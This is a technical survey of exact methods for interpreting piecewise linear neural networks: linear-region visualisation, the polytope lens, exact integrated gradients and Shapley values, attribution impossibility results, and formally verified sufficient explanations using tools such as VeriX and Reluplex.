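A network's linear regions can be drawn exactly on a two-dimensional slice of its input space. Every point on a plane through three images can be written as p + su + tv, where p, u and v are fixed, so on that plane the network is a function of s and t alone. The first layer divides the plane with straight lines, and each later layer cuts the resulting polygons with more straight lines. SplineCam, which Humayun and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes this partition exactly, without a grid of sample points. Wei and colleagues note that it is designed for visualisation in two dimensions. Within each polygon the logits are linear, so the border between two predicted classes is a straight segment. But the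 picture includes only the regions that the plane crosses. For an image with 784 pixels, a polygon may look wide even though its region is extremely thin in one of the other 782 dimensions.

### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using linear regions to explain what a network has learned. Researchers studying networks' internal mechanisms had first looked for meaning in single units, but many units respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A common alternative is to look for meaningful *directions*, which are weighted combinations of units. On the simplest version of this view, lengthening a hidden vector should strengthen a feature without changing its meaning. But when Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations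 for a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1's prediction changed to "cheetah".

Black and colleagues start from the space of activations at a hidden layer, which the later units divide into polytopes. They call a polytope's activation pattern, written as ones and zeros, its *spline code*. The codes of two adjacent polytopes differ in a single unit, so unless some weights are unusually large, the network should transform activations in both polytopes in similar ways. A feature would then be a group of nearby polytopes with similar transformations. They drew three predictions from this idea and tested them on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2.

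Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning. They clustered hidden activations and found that most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA in GPT-2 small. Clustering the spline codes alone also worked, grouping "http" with "https" in an early layer of GPT-2 and different terms for patients in medical trials in later layers. This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because they expected any method that groups sufficiently similar activations to give such clusters. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so its codes record only the sign of each unit's input and do not mark out regions where the network is linear. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small by non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses each activation vector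 as a sum of non-negative parts. Most of these directions seemed to have a single meaning across all polytopes, which is unexpected under a strong version of the polytope view.

They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, they divided the number of units whose state differed between two images by the distance between the images' activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not show this difference. This is their best evidence that training puts boundaries in meaningful places.

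The remaining prediction was that scaling an activation vector would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense, and it was only partly correct. Scaling a vector down took it through a dense shell of boundaries between its original position and the origin. This shell did not appear in untrained networks. Scaling a vector up also changed the class, but where boundaries were sparse. The class can change without the vector crossing any boundary. For example, if two logits within one polytope are 2s + 3 and 3s, where s is the scale, the second is larger when s exceeds 3.

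### Polytopes or directions?

Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence cannot support the proposal. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that a trained network also has about as many regions as a random one. Someone who thinks that directions carry meaning can accept that networks are nonlinear. On this view, each layer uses its nonlinearity to turn meaningful directions into new ones, and the task is to explain that transformation. Listing the pieces on which it is linear does not explain it. Transformers pose a further difficulty for the proposal because they normalise a vector before each block uses it. If the vector's meaning depended on which polytope it was in, this rescaling could change the meaning by moving the vector into another polytope.

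One defence of the polytope lens is that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can exist together. Black and colleagues point out that the direction and polytope views coincide within a single polytope. If every boundary passed through the origin, each polytope would be a cone, and a vector could grow without leaving it, so polytopes would behave much like directions. The polytope lens adds something only where purely linear explanations fail, and normalisation does not remove the nonlinearity inside each layer. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gain outweighed the drawbacks, and acknowledged that their approach may offer little if networks represent most features linearly.

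The density result answers part of the objection, since it depends on training and not just on the use of ReLU. However, a small statistical difference between pairs of images does not explain how the network classifies either of them. Polytopes also do not break a representation into parts. A picture of a dog in snow should involve one feature for the dog and another for the snow, but clustering assigns the picture's activation to a single group. Black and colleagues suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, so that several could be active at once. They left open how to treat attention, where activations from different tokens multiply one another. REALM, the 2026 method that merges regions into a few approximately linear ones, groups regions by the function they compute, so its groups need not correspond to features a person would recognise.

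## Can feature attributions be computed without error?

An *attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are two of the best-known kinds. Both have precise mathematical definitions, but software usually estimates them by sampling. In a piecewise linear network, integrated gradients can be computed without sampling error by using the network's linear regions. Fast exact methods for Shapley values exist only for some kinds of model. Even an exact score may reveal little about how the network behaves near the input.

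### Integrated gradients

The weights of the local linear model can serve as an attribution, but they can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, collects the gradients along the straight line from a *baseline* x′, such as a black image, to the input x. Feature i receives the score

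(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution to x is 2 × ½ = 1.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the output's rate of change along the path gives its total change. Completeness is a form of pointwise equality, since the baseline output plus the sum of the scores equals the output at x.

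In practice, software averages the gradient at evenly spaced points on the path. The usual version, a *left sum*, takes the gradient at the start of each step. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 gradient calls. To judge whether they have used enough calls, users check whether the scores sum to nearly the total that completeness requires.

### Following a line through the network

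Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, replaced the sampling with an exact calculation for piecewise linear networks. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a line segment in the input space passes from one linear region to another. The input to a first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate along the segment, from q at one end to r at the other, so the ReLU switches at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way, if that fraction lies between 0 and 1. Max pooling adds another such point wherever a different entry becomes the largest.

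Between two cuts, the layer's output also moves along a straight line. ExactLine can therefore repeat the procedure on each piece in the next layer and map the new cuts back to the original line. After the last layer, the gradient is constant on every piece. Multiplying it by the feature's change across each piece and summing the results gives the exact integrated gradient.

Their worked example is a toy loan model. Its inputs are age a, in years, and income m, in thousands of dollars:

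approval score = ReLU(−1.7a + m + 3)

premium = ReLU(2a − 1.3m + 3)

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, so the path runs from (20, 30) to (30, 50). The input to the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero one third of the way along. The input to the second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at two thirds. The score's gradient is therefore (0, 0) on the first third of the path and (−1.7, 1) on the rest. The attribution to age is 10 × ⅔ × (−1.7) = −11.33, and the attribution to income is 20 × ⅔ × 1 = 13.33. They sum to 2, the change in the score.

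Sampling in steps of half the path gives other answers:

| Method | Points sampled | Age | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | −11.33 | 13.33 | 2 |
| Left sum | start, midpoint | −8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Right sum | midpoint, end | −17 | 20 | 3 |
| Trapezoidal rule | start, midpoint, end | −12.75 | 15 | 2.25 |

The trapezoidal rule averages the left and right sums. All three approximations are wrong because none of them locates the switch at one third.

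Errors of this size also occur in real networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact integrated gradients for three convolutional networks on the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a black baseline. Left sums with enough samples to pass the completeness check still had mean relative errors of 25%, 24% and 45%. The check can miss such errors because overestimates for some pixels cancel underestimates for others.

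Computing the exact values took an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 gradients per image in the three networks. Left sums came within 5% of those values after an average of 137, 150 and 269 samples, and the trapezoidal rule did so after 92, 92 and 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. On some images, the trapezoidal rule did worse than the left sum. Where exact computation is too slow for everyday use, Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend running it on a test set to find how many samples a network needs. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) addresses where to place the samples.

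ExactLine is practical to run because a line crosses far fewer linear regions than the whole input space contains. With l ReLU layers of d units each, the line splits into at most on the order of dˡ pieces, and in practice most units never switch along it. The algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Consistent with this, *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that in a network with random weights and a single input, the ratio of the expected number of breakpoints to the number of units approaches 1 as the layers widen.

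The exact calculation depends on constant gradients. Of the image models in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), ResNet101 is piecewise linear, but ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, both smooth functions. Integrated gradients are still well defined and complete for the smooth models, but there is no finite list of constant gradients to add up, so the computed attributions again have sampling error.

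### What exact lines revealed about trained networks

ExactLine gives the network's output at every point of a segment, so it has uses beyond attribution. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and varied the distance of an approaching plane. They found a stretch of "strong left" advice, missed by a plot from sampled points, in a part of the line where the network otherwise advised a weak left turn. By combining many lines, they also found a region behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. This method achieves regional equality on each line, but a dangerous region could still lie between the lines.

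Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested an explanation of *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies them. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that such examples exist because networks are too linear, and used this idea to build an attack that shifts every pixel slightly according to the sign of its gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur took the strict form of the hypothesis to mean that an image and its adversarial copy lie in the same linear region, but they found that the line between the two crossed many regions. In one set of results for normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, although for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more.

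The gradient in these pieces differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. This is strong evidence against local linearity, which would require a roughly constant gradient. It is weaker evidence against the attack's rationale, because the change in output depends on how the gradients add up along the line, and large variations between pieces can partly cancel. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, but the experiments could not establish whether having fewer pieces causes the resistance.

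### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a model with n features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. Equivalently, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when feature i appears, and average over all possible orders. Software for these scores usually goes by the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

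The loan model has only two orders to average. With (20, 30) as the baseline, the approval score starts at 0. If age changes first, the score stays at 0, and income then raises it to 2. If income changes first, the score jumps to 19, and age then lowers it to 2. Age receives (0 − 17)/2 = −8.5 and income receives (2 + 19)/2 = 10.5. These also sum to 2, but they are not the integrated gradients of −11.33 and 13.33. (Age's score matches the left sum above only by coincidence.)

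Both pairs of scores are free of error, so accuracy can't be the reason to prefer one. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a starker case, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients also depend on the choice of a straight path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy the same axioms except possibly symmetry, which requires equal scores for interchangeable features with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are uniquely determined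 by their axioms, and identifies other sets of axioms that do determine the method uniquely.

The definition of v(S) also depends on how the unknown features are handled. *Baseline* SHAP replaces them with fixed values. *Interventional* SHAP averages the model's output over replacements drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the known features. *Conditional* SHAP averages only over cases that match the known features, so it accounts for correlations between features.

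### When exact Shapley values are feasible

Direct calculation requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets of features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features. Faster exact algorithms rely on the structure of the model. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that baseline and interventional values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict a number, even when a hidden Markov model describes the dependence between features. Conditional values for the same models are intractable when the distribution comes from a dataset. Even baseline values are intractable in general for neural networks and for tree ensembles that vote on a class.

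Changing the definition of an attribution can also make exact computation tractable. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) studies asymmetric Shapley values, which take a causal graph into account. It shows how to compute them in polynomial time for decision trees under naive Bayes distributions, where ordinary Shapley values are intractable.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends exact Shapley computation to a broader class of models. A model with discrete inputs is equivalent to a large multi-dimensional array with one entry per possible input, and a *tensor network* stores such an array as many small linked arrays. In a *tensor train*, the links form a chain, and the Shapley calculation can proceed along it. If the data distribution is also a tensor train, parallel processors can do the calculation in time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the problem's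 size. The result also covers decision trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks, because each can be rewritten as a tensor train.

The same rewriting works for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. The running time is polynomial if the width of the network is fixed, whatever its depth. Fixing only the depth does not help, because the problem is intractable even with a single hidden layer. Without binarization, computing exact attributions is intractable in general even for one sigmoid unit with binary inputs. The polynomial-time result is of little use for ordinary networks, which have real-valued weights and are often hundreds of units wide.

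Another option is to replace the network with a model that is easier to analyse. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) fits a tensor network as a surrogate and computes Shapley values in milliseconds. These values are exact for the surrogate, but any difference between it and the original network remains as error.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes proven upper and lower bounds on each Shapley value directly from the original network. The algorithm starts with all the feature sets in one group and bounds v(S) across the group by passing bounds through the network layer by layer. If the bounds are too far apart, it picks a feature and splits the group into sets with and without it. Adding up the groups' bounds, weighted by each group's share of the Shapley formula, gives bounds on the true Shapley value. In the worst case, the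 algorithm keeps splitting until every group contains a single set, but it can stop much earlier if the network is linear, or nearly linear, across a group.

On an MNIST image divided into 64 patches, the algorithm found the exact values in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10¹⁹ sets of patches. Boetius and colleagues attribute this to the value function being constant across many sets. They also obtained exact values for tabular data with up to 2²⁵ sets, and useful bounds for one dataset with 2⁶⁰ sets. Results depended heavily on the data, and the method failed to reach tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. Plain enumeration was faster for problems with up to 2²⁰ sets.

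Piecewise linearity makes exact attributions faster to compute but is not essential. On a dataset of mushrooms, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, and 70 and 670 seconds for networks with the smooth activation functions Swish and tanh. Computing bounds within 1% of the output took 20, 35 and 37 seconds, respectively.

### What an exact score leaves unknown

People often read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The paper proves that such conclusions are unjustified in general, even if the attributions are exact.

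The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two small ReLU models illustrate the argument. Let A(z) = z and B(z) = 2z − ReLU(3z − 4), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness forces a score of exactly 2 in each case. Yet near the input, raising z raises A and lowers B. Models that behave identically near the input can also receive different scores. The model C(z) = z + 10 ReLU(1 − z) is identical to A for all z above 1, but its score is 2 − 10 = −8. Completeness makes the score depend on the model's output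 at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because it gives a model that uses only one of them the same score as in the one-feature case.

In the general theorem, a user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has when one feature varies within a distance δ of the input. For example, the output might rise or fall, or it might respond or stay constant. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Each is a worst case over all the models with that behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

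specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would reach the bound, so no way of interpreting the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature has room to vary around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the interval of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with a suitable piecewise linear function elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks are flexible enough to do this, so the counterexamples exist even among networks whose piecewise linearity allows integrated gradients to be computed exactly.

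This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still be informative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing by much on images, where each feature was a single pixel. The experiments used 20-step sums for integrated gradients and sampled estimates for SHAP, so some of the failures might come from approximation error, but the theorem applies even when attributions are computed exactly.

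*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete, as the paper defines those terms. The proof relies on the existence of different models that fit the data about equally well, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider explanations of a given model.

Their theorem leaves several routes open. If the model is known to be linear, the scores do reveal its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient reliably distinguishes a feature that matters from one that does not. For larger changes, one can query the model directly. Suppose the output either ignores a feature or changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and its slope never exceeds L. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that uses n random queries, never raises a false alarm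 and detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries are enough for 90% sensitivity. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching an estimated 20,000 for ten features.

ExactLine can determine the effect of one feature in a piecewise linear network without random queries. In the loan model, with income fixed at 50, the approval score is 53 − 1.7a for ages a from 25 to about 31.2, and zero from there to 35. This formula gives the effect of age throughout the range, which neither −11.33 nor −8.5 does.

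## Can we prove that a few input features settle a decision?

Even an exact attribution may not show what would happen to a prediction if a feature changed. A *sufficient explanation* answers one version of that question. It is a set of features such that, while they keep their current values, the prediction provably stays the same however the other features vary within a stated set of inputs, here called the allowed set.

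*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates why the proof matters with a model that diagnoses skin disease. The model might give different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones, and an explanation that listed only features of the lesion would hide this bias. That explanation would fail a test of sufficiency if the allowed set included the other skin tones.

The allowed set can be the full range of every free feature. For images, researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, choose a radius ε, and let each free pixel change by at most ε.

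### Minimal and smallest explanations

The set of all features is always sufficient, because no feature is left to vary, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient explanation is *minimal* if dropping any one of its features would make it insufficient. It is a *smallest* explanation if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can have more features than a smallest one.

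Consider a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 that predicts "positive" when its output is above 0:

y = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5

At (1, 1, 1) the output y is 1.5. Fixing x₁ at 1 keeps y at 0.5 or more, so {x₁} is sufficient. Fixing both x₂ and x₃ at 1 does the same. Fixing only one of them is not enough, because the other two inputs can then fall to 0 and give −0.5. {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are therefore both minimal, but {x₁} is the smallest. Wu and colleagues call their explanations "optimal", meaning minimal.

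### Turning the claim into a query

A neural network verifier can test a set of features by searching for an allowed input that keeps those features at their current values but receives a different prediction. Such an input is a *counterexample*. If the verifier proves that none exists, the set is sufficient.

The two-input network from the earlier sections computes

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5.

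Suppose the network predicts "positive" when y is above 0, and both features can range from 0 to 1. At (1, 0.5), y is 1. If x₂ stays at 0.5, both hidden units receive x₁ − 0.5. For x₁ of 0.5 or more, both are on and y = x₁. For smaller x₁, both are off and y = 0.5. The output is at least 0.5 either way, so {x₂} is sufficient.

If we fix x₁ at 1 instead, the hidden units receive 1 − x₂ and x₂, which are never negative. The output is then 2.5 − 3x₂, which falls to −0.5 at x₂ = 1, so {x₁} is not sufficient. The counterexample (1, 1) also rules out the empty set, which fixes no features. Therefore {x₂} is both a minimal sufficient set and the smallest one.

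### How a verifier splits the problem into cases

The same reasoning by cases works for any ReLU network. Each case covers one linear region, so finding the lowest output there is a linear program, which standard software can solve. A verifier that works through all the cases is *sound*, meaning everything it proves is true, and *complete*, meaning it eventually answers every query. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.) However, each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so practical verifiers try to avoid most splits.

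Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, delays splitting units into cases. It gives each hidden unit two variables, a for its input and h for its output, and at first ignores the requirement that h = max(0, a). The remaining constraints are linear, and Reluplex solves them with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. If they have no solution, no counterexample exists. If they have one, some units may violate the ignored requirement, for example with a = −1 and h = 2. Reluplex repairs such a unit by changing one of the two values, adjusts other variables to satisfy the linear constraints again, and repeats. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only if repeated repairs fail. A solution in which every unit meets its requirement is a counterexample.

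Later verifiers mostly use *branch and bound*. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier complete methods are special cases of it. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by adjusting the free features to favour another class. If the search fails, it uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's logit minus the largest other logit. A positive bound proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of the ReLU, and repeats the process on each. If a case has no undecided ReLUs, the verifier only has to solve a linear program.

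A good relaxation can make splitting unnecessary. In the query that fixes x₂ at 0.5, both hidden units output numbers between 0 and 0.5. Treating these ranges as independent gives y ≥ 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which isn't quite enough to prove that y is above 0. A tighter relaxation encloses the graph of each ReLU in a triangle. If a unit receives a number a between −0.5 and 0.5, its output is at least 0, at least a, and at most (a + 0.5)/2. These bounds give y ≥ 0.25, which proves that y is above 0 without splitting. Splitting the units gives the true minimum of 0.5.

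In practice, verifiers stop after a time limit, so even a method that is complete in theory leaves some queries unanswered.

### Dropping features one at a time

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is the *deletion algorithm*. It starts with all the features fixed and goes through them in some order. For each feature, it uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can change when that feature and those already dropped are free to vary. It drops the feature if the prediction can't change and keeps it fixed otherwise.

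The algorithm needs to test each feature only once, because a counterexample showing that a feature must stay in the explanation remains a counterexample when more features become free. The number of queries therefore equals the number of features.

The order in which the algorithm tests the inputs can affect the result. In the three-input network, it drops x₁ and ends with {x₂, x₃} if it tests x₁ first, but ends with {x₁} if it tests x₂ and x₃ first.

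### VeriX

VeriX combines the deletion algorithm with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Wu and colleagues prove that its explanations are sufficient if the verifier is sound, and minimal if the verifier is also complete. When the verifier can't answer a query, VeriX keeps the feature, so the explanation may be larger than necessary but is still sufficient. Each failed proof also produces a counterexample without extra computation, so with a complete verifier the user gets one for every feature in the explanation.

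VeriX keeps explanations small by trying to drop the least sensitive pixels first. It measures a pixel's sensitivity by how much the network's confidence changes when that pixel alone is set to zero or inverted. Wu and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic sign photographs, with a limit of 300 seconds per query. At ε = 0.05, MNIST explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds. At ε = 0.005, GTSRB explanations averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. When pixels were tried in random order, the averages rose to 294 pixels for MNIST and 384 for GTSRB. According to De Palma and colleagues, researchers had computed minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

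Wu and colleagues also tried DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that computes bounds without splitting. On MNIST it reduced the time to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew to 331 pixels. On GTSRB, where the radius was much smaller, it saved no time and the explanations grew only to 385 pixels.

Anchors, a sampling method by the creators of LIME, looks for image patches that are nearly sufficient to settle the prediction. It took 13 seconds on MNIST and 26 on GTSRB. Wu and colleagues pasted each explanation's patches onto 1,000 other images. The prediction stayed the same every time for 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 GTSRB explanations. They give VeriX a score of 100% in the same comparison, but its proof covers only small changes to the pixels outside the explanation, and a new background can change those pixels completely.

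The explanations often included parts of an image that look empty. For a handwritten 2, VeriX kept some dark background pixels as well as the strokes, and Wu and colleagues suggest that white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. They also applied VeriX to a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using 27 by 54 pixel images from a camera on the wing. Because the estimate is a number, sufficiency here means that it changes by no more than a chosen tolerance. These explanations included the centreline and, in some images, the empty tarmac at the bottom, where a line could have appeared.

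### Proving sufficiency on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues speed up each query by running it on a smaller version of the network. They merge neurons that behave similarly over the allowed inputs, such as sigmoid units that all output almost 1, and bound the error that merging introduces. The merged network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the others, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

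If the ranges overlap, the algorithm takes a counterexample from the merged network and runs it through the original. If the original network also changes its prediction, the feature must stay in the explanation. If not, merging caused the failure, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a three-feature network, using a simplified form of merging. With features 2 and 3 fixed and all three hidden neurons merged, the losing class scores at most 28 and the winning class at least 31, so the two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, the losing class ranges from 4 to 28 and the winning class from 17 to 59, so the ranges overlap. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

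They compared the method with the ordinary deletion algorithm on three image datasets. The explanation sizes in the table are averages when both methods had to stop at the time limit:

| Dataset | Time, full network | Time, with merging | Time limit | Pixels, full network | Pixels, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
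| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Without a time limit, both methods reach the same explanation, so merging saves time but can't make the explanation smaller. Minimality depends on a verifier that can resolve every query on the original network if necessary. Anchors and another sampling method, SIS, produced sufficient explanations for at most a quarter of the images in each dataset.

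### Reusing work between queries

Successive queries in the deletion algorithm differ by only one feature, but the methods above answer each one from scratch. FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, instead begins each branch-and-bound search with the splits from the previous one. It looks for a counterexample by taking the most promising input from the previous search and changing only the newly freed pixel. It also tries to free large groups of pixels with a single query, halving a group whenever the query fails. Once a query for a single pixel fails, it tests the remaining pixels one by one.

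The table gives average results over 100 images for networks with two hidden layers, compared with testing pixels one by one (as VeriX does) and with relying on halving throughout:

| ReLUs | Dataset | ε | Pixels in explanation | One by one | Halving only | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
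| 100 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

Most of the gain came from the faster search for counterexamples. Reusing splits helped on the networks with 100 ReLUs but not on much larger ones.

De Palma and colleagues also tried convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, taken from earlier work on training networks for provable robustness. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, explanations took about four hours per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10, and contained 452 and 731 pixels on average. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in these explanations was there only because a query had timed out. The large sizes may therefore reflect the verifier more than the network.

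Their alternative is a *verifier-optimal* explanation, which separates pixels with a counterexample from pixels whose status is unknown. When a query runs out of time, the algorithm labels the pixel unknown but leaves it free to change in later queries. Letting more pixels change at once makes counterexamples easier to find. On MNIST, this gave an average of 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unknown pixels, and took 74 minutes per image. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 467 and 266 pixels, and 109 minutes. Each average covers only three images.

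Fixing both groups of pixels still provably settles the decision. But a counterexample may rely on changes to unknown pixels, so it does not prove that the explanation needs the pixel being tested. De Palma and colleagues argue that the division is informative anyway, and in one of their examples the pixels with counterexamples trace a recognisable change from one digit to another.

### Ruling out one particular mistake

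Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their method, ViTaX, therefore lets the user choose which alternative class to rule out. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score, then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε without letting the chosen class overtake the predicted one.

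ViTaX varies the highlighted pixels and fixes the rest, and its proof does not rule out a third class winning, so the result is not a sufficient explanation. But the narrower question takes much less computation to answer, because a binary search along the ranking needs only about ten queries for an MNIST image. In tests on 100 images per dataset, ViTaX took 12 seconds on MNIST and 47 on GTSRB, while VeriX took 700 and 1,536 seconds.

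On MNIST, the average explanation had 121 features for ViTaX and 472 for VeriX. On GTSRB, the averages were 31 and 765. Wang and colleagues count the smaller sets as an advantage, even though ViTaX searches for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can safely vary. A small set means the proof covers few pixels, either because the network is fragile or because the verifier's bounds are loose. On a smaller MNIST network, an exact solver certified 130 pixels on average and an approximate one certified 111.

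Wang and colleagues also applied ViTaX to larger networks, including one with 693,802 parameters, at about a minute per image. For these networks they used a solver called CP-Star, citing a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so the guarantee may hold only with high probability.

### How much the result depends on the set-up

Whether a set of fixed features is a sufficient explanation depends on the radius ε, the most that each free feature can change. In the two-input network at (1, 0.5), suppose the features must also stay between 0 and 1. If ε is below 0.25, the output can't fall below 1 − 4ε, which is positive, so the empty set is sufficient. At ε = 0.3, the empty set fails, but fixing either feature is enough. {x₁} and {x₂} are then both minimal explanations, and the deletion algorithm returns whichever feature it tests last. If the free features can take any value between 0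 and 1, {x₂} is the only minimal explanation.

The features outside an explanation, which Wu and colleagues call irrelevant, are irrelevant only while the features inside it keep their values. At ε = 0.3, for example, the explanation {x₁} leaves out x₂, yet changing both features together can flip the prediction.

On images, a radius that is too small makes the explanation empty, and one that is too large makes it cover most of the picture. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that no pixel was needed at a radius of ε = 0.01. They suggest computing explanations for a series of radii and colouring each pixel by the largest change it can undergo, so that the user can see the effect of ε.

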